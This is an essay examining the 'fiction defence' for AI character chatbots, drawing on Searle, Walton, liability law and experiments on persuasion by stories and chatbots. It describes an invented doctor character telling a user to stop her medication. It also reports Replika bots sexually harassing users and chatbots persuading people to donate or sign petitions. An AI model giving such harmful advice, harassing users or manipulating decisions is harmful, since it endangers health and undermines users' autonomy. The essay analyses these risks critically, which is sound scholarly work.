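# Does Calling It Fiction Limit Responsibility for Persuasive AI Characters?

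## The claim that role-play is only fiction

An AI character is a chatbot that speaks as a particular person or figure, real or invented. People talk to characters such as detectives, dead philosophers, cartoon heroes and boyfriends, sometimes for an evening and sometimes for months. In these conversations, called role-play, the user, the chatbot or both speak as someone they are not. Companies that offer AI characters often describe everything the characters say as fiction that users should take as entertainment. This description leads easily to the fiction defence, the claim that because a character's output is fiction or entertainment, its maker is less responsible, or not responsible at all, for its effects. Since 2024 bereaved families have taken chatbot companies to court, which has given practical importance to an old puzzle in the philosophy of fiction.

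### How an AI character works

Every character runs on a language model, a program trained on a huge body of text to continue whatever text it receives. The character starts as a few written fields. On Character.AI, for years the best-known service of this kind (the company filed for bankruptcy in October 2026), users could build characters for others to talk to by typing a name, a short description and an opening greeting. They could also add a long description of up to 500 letters and spaces, and a free-form "definition" of up to 32,000.

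In *A Large-Scale Analysis of Public-Facing, Community-Built Chatbots on Character.AI*, Lee and Joseph (2026) studied 2.1 million greetings by around a million users. Only 33% of the bots had a long description, and 4% had a definition. The sample is not random, since the crawl began with creators on the site's front page and spread to the users they followed. Still, it suggests that the typical character was a name, a tagline and an opening scene, and that the model supplied nearly everything else.

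When a user types a message, the software gives the model the character's description and the conversation so far, and the model produces the next line. Creators can also write sample dialogue to show how the character talks. SillyTavern, a program for chatting with characters, drops these samples block by block when there isn't room for them, so in a long conversation they may disappear altogether. *Character Book*, Character.AI's guide for creators, lists four influences on a reply: the attributes the creator wrote, feedback such as star ratings, the persona the user has set up, and the current conversation. It also warns that if a user strays from a word game the creator had planned, the character may follow.

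*The Sorrows of Young Chatbot Users* (Voinea, Register and colleagues, 2026) compares novels, video games and chatbots as ways of engaging with fiction. A reader of Dostoevsky's *The Idiot* cannot warn Prince Myshkin of what is coming, because Dostoevsky fixed the text for every reader. A video game gives the player some freedom within limits set by the developer. A chatbot replies to the user, and no person writes its replies or reads them before they appear.

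The user is also a character in the story. Voinea and colleagues discuss the case of Ayrin, a 28-year-old woman who set up ChatGPT to act as a boyfriend named Leo. She specified Leo's temperament and brought in facts from her own life, and the model added plot elements, including two other lovers. Unlike a novel, the story had no set ending, and Leo was available at any hour through an interface that looked much like the one people use to text their friends.

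### Three claims in one

The fiction defence, in its strongest form, rests on a comparison with novels. A novelist who writes a poisoner's monologue is not recommending poison, and if novelists had to answer for their villains' opinions, they would soon stop writing villains worth reading. An AI character gives one person the kind of fiction that a novel gives thousands. The user picks the character, knows that a machine is writing the lines, often writes half the scene, and can close the app at any moment. There may also be a fiction disclaimer, an on-screen notice or contract term telling users to treat what a character says as made up. Character.AI put one in the box where users type. If courts treated each line as the company's own advice, companies would make every character cautious and the characters would all sound alike. Many adults would then lose something they enjoy because a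 few people misread it.

There is a good deal in this, and the worry about dull characters is a serious one. But the argument runs together three claims that need quite different kinds of support:

- Fictional sentences assert nothing. This is a claim about language, and philosophers can argue for it or against it without leaving their desks.
- The law protects fiction as expression. Here the answer depends on the country, on the kind of lawsuit and on what judges have decided before.
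- Users know that it is fiction and accept it as fiction. Only evidence about actual users can settle this.

Each claim can be true while the others are false. A newspaper editorial makes assertions, for example, and the law still protects it. A lonely user may take seriously a sentence that nobody asserted. The claim about users is also ambiguous, because a person can know that the speaker is invented and still believe what the speaker says. Psychologists have tested this possibility with printed stories.

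### Searle on pretending to assert

The best-known argument for the claim about assertion comes from Searle's *The Logical Status of Fictional Discourse* (1975), which compares a *New York Times* report with the opening of a novel by Iris Murdoch. When the reporter writes that officials rejected an idea of President Nixon's, the sentence must be true and not already obvious to everyone, and she must believe it and be able to give evidence for it. Murdoch takes on none of these commitments when she writes that a young lieutenant pottered in a garden outside Dublin in April 1916.

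On Searle's account, Murdoch is instead pretending to assert. Pretending to be Nixon to get past the Secret Service is deception, but pretending to be Nixon in a game of charades is not, and novelists pretend in the second sense. Author and reader share conventions that suspend the usual commitments of assertion without changing what the words mean. A novelist therefore cannot lie in telling her story, because lying breaks a rule of sincerity that does not apply to her storytelling.

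Although the argument so far supports the fiction defence, other parts of the same paper make it harder for a company to rely on. Searle distinguishes a work of fiction from fictional discourse because a work of fiction usually contains other kinds of discourse too. Tolstoy's remark about happy families at the start of *Anna Karenina* is a genuine assertion inside a novel. The London of the Sherlock Holmes stories is the real city, so Conan Doyle would have made a mistake if he had sent Holmes from Baker Street to Paddington by an impossible route. The test of what an author is committed to is what would count as a mistake, and it applies to sentences in stories too.

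Searle holds that the author's intentions, not the words of a text, make it fiction. On his account, a playwright mostly does not pretend but gives actors serious instructions for pretending, much as a recipe gives instructions for making a cake. A character's creator fits this role quite well, since a character description also gives instructions for pretending. It is less clear that a language model fits the role of the actor, because a human actor intends to pretend, and whether a model intends anything is disputed. Dung and Thormann (2026) offer, as a first approximation, a definition of role-play by a model that does not require intentions: behaving to some degree like an agent with mental states without having any. This may describe the model correctly, but it is not pretending in Searle's sense, which requires an intention to pretend.

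### Walton on make-believe, and the chatbot as a prop

Kendall Walton's theory, from *Mimesis as Make-Believe* (1990), accounts better for fiction without an author. Walton starts from children's games. When children agree that the floor is lava, they have a rule about what to imagine, and the carpet becomes a prop, an object whose real features determine what the players are to imagine. A novel is a prop for a more elaborate game, but a prop doesn't have to be made for that purpose. Walton gives the example of a rock whose cracks happen to spell out the beginning of a story about three bears. A passer-by could enjoy it as a story although no one wrote it.

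Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, carries this over to machines. On most theories of meaning, words mean something because a speaker has intentions, follows social conventions or stands in the right causal relation to things in the world. Chatbots seemed to do none of this, so their output should be literally meaningless. Mallory's answer is that it is "fictionally meaningful": the text is a prop, and the user plays a game in which someone is speaking. (Mallory limits the argument to the systems of 2023 and allows that later ones might escape it.)

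The main example is ELIZA, a program Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s that parodied a psychotherapist by playing a character named DOCTOR. Weizenbaum's secretary, who had watched him build it, asked him to leave the room while she typed to it. He concluded that even brief contact with a simple program could delude normal people. Mallory thinks the secretary wanted privacy, since she would presumably have worried about switching the machine off at night if she had believed it had a mind. Mallory concedes that Weizenbaum was there and that some people who talk to chatbots are deluded.

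If this is right, it gives some support to the claim that users know they are playing, but none to the idea that the game has no effects outside it. People often play such games to learn about the real world. Someone who hears "Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot" imagines a boot and learns where a town is. Someone who asks the voice assistant Siri when a film starts imagines that Siri has answered, then goes to a real cinema at that time. Mallory describes this as exporting a claim from the game into daily life, and the account covers ticket-booking systems and pocket calculators as well as pirates. That breadth is a problem for the fiction defence, because if "it asserts nothing" were a sufficient excuse, it would also excuse a booking system that sent passengers to the wrong station.

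Other philosophers who treat chatbots as fictional characters have also stressed their real effects. Krueger and Roberts (2024), in *Real Feeling and Fictional Time in Human-AI Interactions*, argue that the make-believe can steady, prolong or intensify a person's actual emotions. Ayrin seems to agree: she did not believe that Leo was real, but "the effects that he has on my life are real". Roberts has since warned that AI characters mix the imaginary with the real, because they can discuss the day's headlines, and that a friendly character may persuade users of things that are false or unethical (Neuroscience News, *AI Make-Believe Allows Deep Emotional Bonds Without Moral Guilt*). *Chatbot-fictionalism and empathetic AI* (2025) portrays philosophers of this school as not very worried, which seems a little unfair to Roberts. It concludes that the comparison with interactive fiction is illuminating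 but leaves the ethical concerns unchanged, which is hard to dispute.

Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, deny that the characters models simulate are a special case of fictional characters like Frodo Baggins. They compare a chatbot conversation with a game of Dungeons and Dragons in which one friend plays a queen and another plays a bard. An observer could predict the game by crediting the queen and the bard with beliefs and desires, but the two players' minds explain everything more simply, so the queen and the bard have no minds of their own. Keeling and Street argue that a chatbot conversation has no such simpler explanation, and that the best way to predict what comes next is to attribute beliefs and desires to the character. On one respectable theory of mind, that is enough for the character to have them. Keeling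 and Street present this view as plausible but leave open whether the theory is true. If it is, an AI character might mean what it says, which would undermine the claim about assertion.

### The doctor who says stop

An invented case shows what the claim about assertion does and does not achieve. Suppose someone creates a character called Dr. Vance, described as a "brilliant heart specialist, breaks every rule, always right". Another user spends half an hour with Dr. Vance in an imaginary emergency ward, then mentions that her blood pressure tablets make her dizzy. The model continues the text as a man who breaks every rule might, and writes, "The tablets are doing you no good, so stop taking them tonight."

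In a hospital novel, Dr. Vance might say the same words to a patient called Ruth. The novelist asserts nothing about Ruth's tablets, because Ruth is deliberately invented. A reader who takes the same drug might be tempted to act on the words, but they don't refer to that reader. The novelist also decides what happens next, and may well have Ruth collapse later in the book.

In the chat, "you" refers to the woman at the keyboard, and "the tablets" are the ones in her bathroom. Both are real, as London is in the Holmes stories. By Searle's test, a claim about whether she needs the tablets can therefore be mistaken. "Stop taking them" is an instruction, so it is neither true nor false and asserts nothing. That doesn't matter here, because a person can follow an instruction without anyone having asserted anything.

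A defender of the company can fairly reply that the woman may have been playing a patient, and that her tablets were as imaginary as the ward. Drayson (2021), in *What we talk about when we talk about mental states*, contrasts telling a neighbour "Your cat is on my porch" with telling a niece, in a game, "Your giraffe is on my spaceship". The giraffe makes it obvious that the speaker is pretending, but blood pressure tablets are ordinary enough that the transcript could be identical whether the user was acting or confiding. That makes it harder to blame a company for guessing wrong, but it also means that the company cannot just assume that everyone is acting. It could have the model break character and speak plainly, for example to say that it is an AI or to point to help. This would briefly annoy a user who was playing, but it might keep a real patient out of hospital.

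So if the doctor character asserted nothing, it told no lie, but someone may still have done wrong. If a props department gives the actor playing Brutus a real dagger, the stabbing of Caesar is still fictional, but the actor playing Caesar is really injured. People would want to know who supplied the dagger and whether they could have noticed it was real.

### Who might be responsible, and for what

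Responsibility here can be legal, regulatory or moral. Legal liability means a court can make someone compensate a person they have injured. A regulatory duty is a rule that a legislature or agency sets for a whole type of business, such as a duty to tell users they are talking to a machine. Authorities can enforce it even if nobody has been harmed. Moral responsibility concerns who deserves blame, whether or not a court or regulator can act.

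For moral responsibility, Voinea and colleagues use a deliberately minimal standard: people are responsible for harm that arises from what they do or make if a reasonably prudent person could have foreseen it and taken steps against it. They argue that a chatbot company bears more responsibility than a novelist, even though it does not write the lines, because it can watch for patterns across conversations and change the product after release. Goethe, whose *The Sorrows of Young Werther* (1774) was followed by reports of suicides among young men, could not see how each reader responded to the book or change the copies they already owned. In contrast, when chatbots on the companion app Replika were sexually harassing users, the app's maker reduced their capacity for erotic role-play. Companies also choose features that blur the line between fiction and life, such as memory of past chats or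 a message about having missed the user, which produce what Voinea and colleagues call "leaky" fiction.

The argument has limits, which its proponents partly admit. Monitoring software misses sarcasm and context, and some harms are unpredictable. Closer monitoring also means that companies examine conversations people consider private. But these limits do little to weaken the argument in the case of Dr. Vance, because a company can easily foresee that some users will bring real symptoms to a doctor character.

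"The company" may be several parties. The model's developer decided how the model handles medical subjects in general and may never have heard of Dr. Vance. The platform (sometimes the same firm) hosts the character, designs the screen, and can filter replies or take the character down. The character's creator may be a teenager who typed a one-line description, though a creator who added a fake medical licence would be more to blame. The user steered the conversation and could have called her real doctor, but how much that matters surely depends on whether she is a healthy adult, a child or someone in a crisis. More than one of these parties can be to blame, but it makes no sense to blame Dr. Vance. Fisher argues in *Fictionalism about Agentic AI* that AI agents are accountable for their decisions only within the fiction, which leaves the people and firms outside it to answer for what happens.

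### Some legal terms

Suppose that the user stops the tablets, has a stroke and sues in an American court. The company would probably begin with a motion to dismiss, a request to end the lawsuit at the start. The judge would assume that her factual allegations are true and decide whether the law would then give her anything, so surviving the motion would not mean she had proved them.

Her lawyers might argue that the company broke a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm to others. To win on that ground, she would have to show that the company owed her this duty, failed to meet it, and injured her as a result.

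They might also rely on product liability, which requires makers and sellers to pay when a defective product injures someone. Tech Policy Press' *AI Companies Should Be Liable for the Illegal Conduct of AI Chatbots* argues that these rules cover foreseeable as well as intended uses, that acting on a chatbot's medical answers is a foreseeable use, and that a disclaimer is not a complete defence. This assumes that a chatbot is a product, which companies dispute.

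A design defect is a danger built into how a product works, rather than a fault in one copy of it. A system that keeps every doctor character in role whatever the user reveals could count as defective in this sense, but a server error that garbled a single reply would not be a design defect.

The company would invoke the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which bars government from abridging freedom of speech. Courts are part of government, so the amendment can block a damages award as well as a ban on speech.

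It is unclear whether a language model's output is anyone's speech, so the company might also appeal to listeners' rights, which are an audience's First Amendment interest in receiving speech, whoever or whatever produces it. It could argue that users are entitled to hear Dr. Vance even if the character has no right to speak.

Finally, consumer-protection law forbids deceptive practices, meaning business conduct likely to mislead customers. Most countries have laws to protect consumers, and firms can be liable for failing to protect them (Aaronson and Moreno, 2026). In the United States, a state's attorney general can bring a deceptive-practice case, which focuses on how the company presented its product. A profile that advertised Dr. Vance as a licensed physician could mislead customers even if the small print said every word was invented.

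## Do readers believe what they know is made up? Experiments with stories

Small print like that on Dr. Vance's profile protects users only if people don't believe things they know to be made up. Psychologists have been testing that assumption with printed stories since the early 1990s. Some give two groups the same story, tell one group that it really happened and the other that it is fiction, and compare their beliefs afterwards. Others put false statements about the world into an obviously invented story and then quiz the readers.

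### The same story as fact and as fiction

In *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives*, Green and Brock (2000) asked whether people who become more absorbed in a story also come to agree with it more. They called this absorption "transportation" ("narrative transportation" in later work) and measured it with a 15-item questionnaire on topics including mental images, emotion and mind-wandering.

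In their first three experiments, American students read "Murder at the Mall", a nine-page story in which a psychiatric patient stabs a little girl to death in a shopping centre. In the first experiment, some students read a version laid out like a newspaper, with a note in bold type saying that the events had recently happened in Ohio. Others read a version laid out like a literary magazine and labelled as a short story. The students then answered questions such as how often people are stabbed in malls and whether psychiatric patients should be allowed out unsupervised.

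Among the 97 students in the first experiment, the label had no detectable effect on how absorbed they were or what they believed. Readers who were more absorbed thought violence was more likely, whichever label they had seen. Green and Brock got much the same result for the label with 69 students and then with 274, some of whom learned that the story was a doctor's dream.

There was a problem, though, because many students got the label wrong afterwards. In the third experiment it stood at the top of every page, which makes it about as persistent as the notice in Character.AI's typing box, and a third of the students still misidentified the story. The commonest mistake was to report that the fictional version was true. (As it happens, it was true. Green and Brock had adapted it from a nonfiction bestseller, and some students may have been giving their own opinion of the story instead of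 recalling the label.)

An experiment can't show how knowing that a story is fiction affects readers if they miss the label. Among students who remembered the label correctly, a few differences appeared. In the second experiment, those who thought they had read a news report were more in favor of restricting psychiatric patients than those who knew it was fiction, scoring 95.7 versus 84.5 on an index built from two 60-point scales. The third experiment produced a weaker difference in the same direction. In the first, however, the fiction readers thought violence more likely than the news readers did. These groups were small, and students who remember a label may differ in other ways from students who forget it, so the differences are weak evidence about the label's effect.

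To address this problem, the fourth experiment had students circle whether their story was fiction or a historical account before reading it, then showed them the correct answer. The story, "Two Were Left", is three pages long and follows a starving boy and his dog on an ice floe, who resist killing each other and are still alive when a plane comes. Of the 84 students in the fiction group, only one later got the label wrong. Readers of either version agreed more with statements about loyalty and friendship than 135 students who had read an unrelated story or none. Readers of the story averaged 4.75 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.50 for the others, a gap of about four-tenths of a standard deviation (a measure of how much people's answers vary). The label again made no significant difference.

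This is good evidence that a fiction label doesn't cancel a story's effect, because if it did, the two groups of readers would have differed widely in their beliefs. It is much weaker evidence that the label does nothing, since a rough calculation from the published averages suggests that if the label had halved the effect, the experiment would have had less than an even chance of detecting the reduction. The choice of beliefs also matters. A fable about loyalty is no worse an argument for loyalty because it was invented, so readers had little reason to discount it because of the label.

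### False facts in invented stories

False statements of fact make a harder test, because a reader who accepts one has made a mistake. Marsh, Meade and Roediger (2003), in *Learning Facts From Fiction*, had people read short stories that mentioned facts about the real world, some of them wrong, and then take a general knowledge test. In three experiments, readers used the stories to answer the questions, repeating errors as well as truths, and did so more after reading the stories more than once. They were aware of using the stories, but reading also made them more likely to think they had known the answers all along, even wrong answers that people rarely gave unless they had read the story.

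*More than true or false* describes a study in which Fazio and colleagues tested whether readers pick up errors from stories only when they don't already know the answer. They asked people simple questions, such as which ocean is the largest, and two weeks later gave them stories containing plausible errors. Readers repeated errors from the stories even on questions they had earlier answered correctly.

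People don't seem to grow out of this effect either. Fazio and Marsh (2008) found in *Older, not younger, children learn more false facts from stories* that older children were more affected, apparently because they remembered the false information better. Marsh, Balota and Roediger also found the effect in healthy older adults in *Learning facts from fiction*.

Marsh and Fazio (2006), in *Learning errors from fiction*, tested warnings and other ways to reduce readers' reliance on errors in stories. Warning students about the errors did not help, nor did rewriting the stories for 11- and 12-year-olds to leave readers more attention for checking. Making readers press a key each time they spotted an error helped somewhat, but according to a summary by Dreyer (2013), they later repeated about 5% of the errors they had noticed. Eslick, Fazio and Marsh (2011), in *Ironic effects of drawing attention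 to story errors*, highlighted the information readers needed to evaluate and found that drawing attention to specific errors made readers more likely to repeat them later.

Warnings work better in research on eyewitnesses. *Misinformation resistance in memory reports of one instance of a repeated event* cites many studies in which witnesses were less likely to adopt mistakes from a later account if they were told it might be wrong. One plausible reason is that witnesses can check the account against their own memory of the event. Someone reading about an unfamiliar subject has nothing similar to check against, and neither does a patient who asks a doctor character about her tablets.

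The readers had some reason to believe what they read, because novelists usually get ordinary facts right, and Marsh and colleagues found that people learned true facts from the stories too. A reader who sees the word "fiction" on a cover can tell that Sherlock Holmes never existed, but not whether the book is right about how far Baker Street is from Paddington. A disclaimer saying that everything a character says is made up covers such facts too, but users can see that it isn't literally true, because a history character will get plenty of dates right. They therefore have to judge each sentence separately, which Marsh and Fazio's readers did not do until the experimenters required it.

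### Does the effect fade?

The influence of an advertisement or a speech usually weakens with time, but the influence of fiction might grow. A reader who discounts a claim because it came from a novel may later remember the claim but forget its source, and so stop discounting it. Psychologists call this a sleeper effect.

In *Persuasive Effects of Fictional Narratives Increase Over Time*, Appel and Richter (2007) tested whether a story's effect on beliefs grows over time. Of their 81 participants in Cologne, 58 read a 19-page story about a student whose kidnapping turns out to be a prank by his friends and parents, and the other 23 read part of an unrelated novel. All 23 readers of an earlier draft of the kidnapping story had recognised it as fiction. Its characters mention 16 supposed facts in passing, half of them false (that exercise weakens the heart and lungs, for example). Half of the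 participants rated their agreement with statements on these subjects on a nine-point scale straight after reading, and the rest did so about two weeks later.

On subjects the story misrepresented, readers tested immediately endorsed the truth 0.34 points less than people who had read the unrelated novel. After two weeks, the difference was 0.61 points. True statements in the story had no significant effect. Readers also felt less certain at first about the misrepresented subjects. Their certainty seemed to recover later, but the change over time was not statistically significant.

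The paper's title somewhat overstates its data. The significant result is that the gap between the effects of true and false statements widened from 0.34 to 0.76 points. About a third of that widening came from readers agreeing slightly more with the true statements. The rest came from growth in the effect of the false statements, but that growth was only about one and a half times its standard error, so chance could easily have produced it. The effect fairly clearly lasted two weeks, but it is much less clear that it grew. It was also small in everyday terms. Readers moved about half a point away from the truth on average, but they did not conclude that exercise was bad for them.

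The largest recent review is also consistent with persuasive effects that last but do not grow. Rahmani, Montano and colleagues (2025), in *The persuasive effects of narrative entertainment*, pooled 77 experimental comparisons involving films, television and radio dramas, with 24,380 participants. The effects were similar in size whether researchers measured them immediately or after a delay.

### How large the effects are, and when a story fails

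Rahmani and colleagues estimated that watching or listening to a drama moved beliefs by 0.32 standard deviations in the direction of its message, compared with seeing nothing or something irrelevant. The shift was 0.28 for attitudes, 0.30 for intentions and 0.21 for behaviour. A shift of 0.3 would move a person in the middle of a group of 100 up about 12 places. Dramas made mainly to entertain were not significantly weaker than those made to educate, which weakens a defence based on the maker's intention to entertain. Effects were smaller in real-world settings than in laboratories and online.

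These figures do not mean that stories are especially persuasive. In 14 comparisons between a drama and the same content presented without a story, Rahmani and colleagues found no significant difference. *Long-term Persuasive Effects in Narrative Communication Research* (Oschatz and Marker, 2020) reviewed 14 studies that tested people both immediately and later, and found that stories had a greater effect than other messages on attitudes and intentions but not on beliefs. *Impact of narratives on persuasion in health communication* (Shen, Sheer and Li, 2015) found only a small overall effect across 25 health studies, a correlation of 0.063, and no significant effect for printed stories. The effects were probably small partly because the studies compared stories with ordinary health messages, which also persuade people.

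The fiction defence depends on fiction being much less persuasive than fact, and reviewers have not found a clear pattern of that kind. *Meta-analytic evidence for the persuasive effect of narratives on beliefs, attitudes, intentions* (Braddock and Dillard, 2016) tested whether a story being fictional changed its effect and found mixed results.

Some fiction fails to persuade. Nera, Pantazi and Klein (2018), in *These Are Just Stories, Mulder*, showed people an episode of *The X-Files* in which a secret elite uses alien technology to take over the United States. They expected viewers to become more inclined to believe in conspiracies. In the first study, the 37 people who answered questions after the 44-minute episode were, if anything, slightly less inclined to believe in them than the 41 who answered beforehand. A second study, with 166 people and only the last eight minutes of the episode,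 found no difference. Across both studies, the researchers calculated that the data favoured no effect over a persuasive effect by 20 to 1.

Nera and colleagues suggest that the plot was too implausible, that people look down on conspiracy theories anyway, and that the episode gave viewers no good arguments. They contrast the episode with Oliver Stone's film *JFK*, which an earlier study had found to affect viewers' beliefs about the Kennedy assassination. Stone had presented his film as the product of serious investigation, and its plot did not involve aliens. These explanations are reasonable, but they were proposed after the results were known, and the experiments did not compare a plausible conspiracy with an implausible one.

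### Why knowing may not be enough

Researchers usually explain fiction's influence by saying that readers become absorbed in the story, forget where a claim came from, or don't argue against what they read. The evidence for each explanation is mixed.

People often respond to an advertisement by thinking of objections, but objecting to a story spoils it. When Green and Brock asked readers to go back and circle anything that seemed false, the more absorbed half circled about 4 passages on average and the less absorbed half about 10.5. This could mean that absorbed readers argue less, or that people who notice false passages find it hard to become absorbed. Marsh and Fazio's experiment with the key is better evidence, because the researchers themselves changed how much readers checked, and the readers then repeated fewer errors.

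Forgetting the source could explain why an effect lasts, but not why beliefs shift as soon as people finish reading. It is also hard to reconcile with the finding that readers knew they were using the stories in the quiz. Appel and Richter did not test this explanation, but they suggest doing so by reminding people where a claim came from just before asking whether they believe it. If forgetting is the cause, the reminder should remove the sleeper effect. *Memory of fictional information* (2023) also argues that keeping track of sources is not a sufficient explanation.

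The best evidence that absorption helps stories persuade comes from Green and Brock's fourth experiment. They told some readers to look for words that would be too hard for a nine- or ten-year-old. These readers were less absorbed than the others and agreed less with the story's values (4.65 against 4.86 on the seven-point scale). They may also have understood less of the story. When Green and Brock controlled for this, the difference in beliefs remained with one measure of understanding but not with another. Oschatz and Marker's review also supports the idea that absorption is part of why stories persuade people immediately.

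Absorption seems a poor explanation, however, for why readers believe false facts. Fazio, Dolan and Marsh found in *Learning misinformation from fictional sources* that people picked up more errors from a list of sentences than from a coherent story, although the story was more engaging. Perhaps absorption matters for attitudes and values, while people accept false facts mainly because they aren't checking them. If so, a user could pick up a mistaken idea about blood pressure from a character without being deeply involved with that character.

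### From stories to conversations

Most of the stories in these experiments took minutes to read, and most of the readers were students. They gave ratings or quiz answers, and a mistake had no consequences for them. A reader who comes to doubt that exercise strengthens the heart may not give up exercise, and is even less likely to give up a medicine. Rahmani and colleagues' estimate for behaviour is more relevant to a lawsuit, but the dramas they reviewed mostly dealt with health and prejudice. A person in a crisis might also react much more strongly than the average volunteer. So these experiments can't show that a fictional character is likely to cause serious harm, or that it caused harm in a particular case.

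Readers also can't question a printed story, but a user who doubts what a character says can ask it whether the claim is true. If the character admits the mistake, asking may have the same effect as the key in Marsh and Fazio's experiment. If it stays in role and gives more reasons, the user may end up more convinced than a reader would be. A character can also apply a general claim to the user's own life, and the conversation can go on for months. Both could make the effect larger, but months of practice might also make users better at spotting false claims. Experiments with printed stories can't show which happens.

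They do justify rejecting a shortcut in the fiction defence. A company can't establish that a character had no influence just by proving that the user saw a disclaimer, or even that she understood it, because Green and Brock's readers understood the label and the story still moved them. (A reminder that the speaker is an AI is a different message and needs its own experiments.)

The contrast between the aliens and the false health facts also suggests which characters deserve most attention. A vampire who says that sunlight burns is unlikely to mislead anyone. Dr. Vance is more worrying because much of what a doctor character says about blood pressure will be true, and a user without medical training can't easily pick out what is false.

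## Do AI characters change what people believe and do? Experiments with role-play

Talking to a chatbot is closer to using an AI character than reading a printed story is, because a chatbot can answer back. Experiments with chatbots measure whether people change their opinions, use an app for longer, or act outside the conversation, for example by signing a petition or giving up a medicine. Each effect needs its own evidence, because one can happen without the others.

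A direct test of the fiction defence would have people talk to the same live character and tell a random half of them that it is fiction. Such a trial is hard to find and may not exist. But researchers have tested chatbots that play roles, have different personalities or behave like friends.

### A chatbot that acts convinced

Sasaki and Inaba (2025), in *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow*, had a chatbot play a fellow listener. They recruited 480 people through a Japanese crowdsourcing site and had GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, argue for healthier eating. One group talked only to this persuader. In the other three groups, a second chatbot called Yuu joined in, supposedly receiving the same advice, and began by raising doubts. Yuu accepted the advice in the third of five rounds in two of these groups, and resisted it to the end in the other. Yuu also had a friendly chat beforehand with participants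 in the group where it resisted and in one of the two where it accepted.

The software staged Yuu's change of mind by giving the model a new instruction, but the change still seemed to influence participants. Those who had chatted with Yuu and then saw it give in moved 0.63 points further towards healthy eating, on a five-point scale, than those whose Yuu held out. Participants' acceptance of the advice also jumped in the round where Yuu gave in, although they rated their acceptance afterwards, while rereading the transcript.

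Compared with the persuader alone, a stubborn Yuu reduced the change by 0.36 points, while a friendly Yuu who gave in increased it by only about 0.27 points, which was not statistically significant. Without the friendly chat, a Yuu who gave in produced slightly less change than the persuader alone. The experiment is therefore better evidence that a sceptical companion weakens persuasion than that a compliant one strengthens it. The score compared how people said they ate before the conversation with how they said afterwards that they would like to eat, and the experiment did not measure what they ate.

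Participants saw Yuu labeled a "dialogue agent" on the screen, so they could tell that it was software, but not that Sasaki and Inaba had scripted its change of mind. A machine's pretended opinion may well influence people who think it is sincere, but that doesn't mean it would also influence people who knew about the script.

### Practising as a language model

Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Train Yourself as an LLM*, had people play the part of a language model. In a tutorial of about 15 minutes, participants did simplified versions of the steps developers use to train a model, predicting the next word of a text, imitating sample answers and picking the better of two replies. In one exercise, they produced persuasive messages about losing weight. A comparison group watched a video on the history of AI. Everyone then talked to a GPT-4o chatbot that asked for a donation to Save the Children,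 tried to persuade them to give money for no particular cause, or steered them towards a featured hotel.

The final sample was 274 people in the United States. The chatbots succeeded with 59% of those who had watched the video and 48% of those who had played the model. After adjusting for people's backgrounds, Fan and colleagues estimated that the tutorial cut the odds of success by 42%, with a margin of error from 4% to 65%. The reduction was not statistically significant in any single scenario. Still, the tutorial seems to have helped more than the warnings, which failed to help Marsh and Fazio's readers. It also took much more effort than reading a fiction disclaimer, and the chatbots still succeeded with nearly half of those who completed it.

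Fan and colleagues told participants that nobody would charge them, and asked them to behave as if the payments were real. The participants were therefore playing make-believe themselves, so what they "paid" is a poor guide to what they would have done with their own money.

Fan and colleagues also asked how well the chatbot had fulfilled its role, and people who rated it higher were more likely to have agreed to its request. But people rated it after making their decisions, so this doesn't show that better acting makes a chatbot more persuasive. A fundraiser's role is to raise funds, so someone who had just donated had good reason to think the chatbot had done its job. The question also didn't cover how well the chatbot played a character.

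Another result gives reason to doubt tests of characters in which a second model plays the user. The scenario in which a chatbot asks for money comes from OpenAI, which had reported that GPT-4o succeeded up to 57% of the time against another model. Among the people who had only watched the video, it succeeded with 11 out of 34 (32%).

### Does a personality help?

*The Bots of Persuasion* (Genç, Niforatos and colleagues, 2026) found that, overall, a chatbot's personality made no difference to people's decisions. In the experiment, 360 people each talked about giving to charity with one of eight chatbots. Each chatbot combined an optimistic or pessimistic attitude, an authoritative or submissive tone, and emotional or rational arguments.

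With about 45 people per personality, the experiment could have missed all but fairly large differences. People thought the pessimistic chatbots were less trustworthy and less competent, but tended to donate more after talking to them. This was despite the fact that people who trusted their chatbot more generally donated more. So a character's influence may not match what users think of it.

In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan and Verberne (2026) had an assistant argue against expert recommendations on everyday decisions. They varied its warmth and how far it tailored its arguments to the user's situation. The neutral version without tailoring was the most persuasive. If the same holds for characters, Dr. Vance's swagger would not make him more convincing and might make him less so.

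None of these chatbots claimed to be an invented person. *Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) comes a little closer. In the experiment, 240 people talked either to GPT-5.5 or to Talkie, a model trained only on English text from before 1930. Participants then predicted how their model would judge various moral situations. Talking to Talkie weakened people's belief that the past was more moral than the present, compared with talking to GPT-5.5.

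Talkie differs from the usual AI character. Yakura and colleagues distinguish it from a current model pretending to live in 1930, which would still have information about later events. Talkie's answers also come from real documents, so participants had some reason to treat them as evidence about the past. People have less reason to treat a Napoleon character's answers that way, since the model may be mixing Napoleon's letters with films about him. Talkie is also much smaller than GPT-5.5, and Yakura and colleagues accept that such differences could account for part of the effect.

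### Persuasion without a character

The best evidence on whether AI changes what people do comes from chatbots that play no character. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, ran two experiments with 14,779 British adults. Models including GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.6 tried to persuade them to sign one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. The conversations lasted seven minutes on average. Participants counted as having signed only if they went to a separate website, entered a name and email address and clicked a button.

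Participants were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign a petition in the first experiment, and 19.7 points more likely in the second, than people who had chatted to an AI about something neutral. Opinions changed less, with support for the petitions rising by 0.15 standard deviations in the second experiment. That is about half the average effect of a drama on beliefs in Rahmani and colleagues' review.

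The approaches that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. Hackenburg and colleagues found no significant correlation between the two, but they compared only 15 sets of conditions in one experiment and eight in the other, so they could easily have missed a moderate one. Models that concentrated on facts about the issue were among the best at changing opinions, but in the second experiment they were the worst at getting signatures (16.2 points, against 23.7 for models free to combine every technique). Opinions changed mainly among people who did not already support the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who did.

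That last finding matters for AI characters because a conversation can affect what someone does without giving them a new belief. It may prompt them to act on an inclination they already had. But signing a petition is quick and harmless, and Hackenburg and colleagues paid people to have the conversations. They leave open whether the same would happen with more serious decisions, such as whether to get vaccinated.

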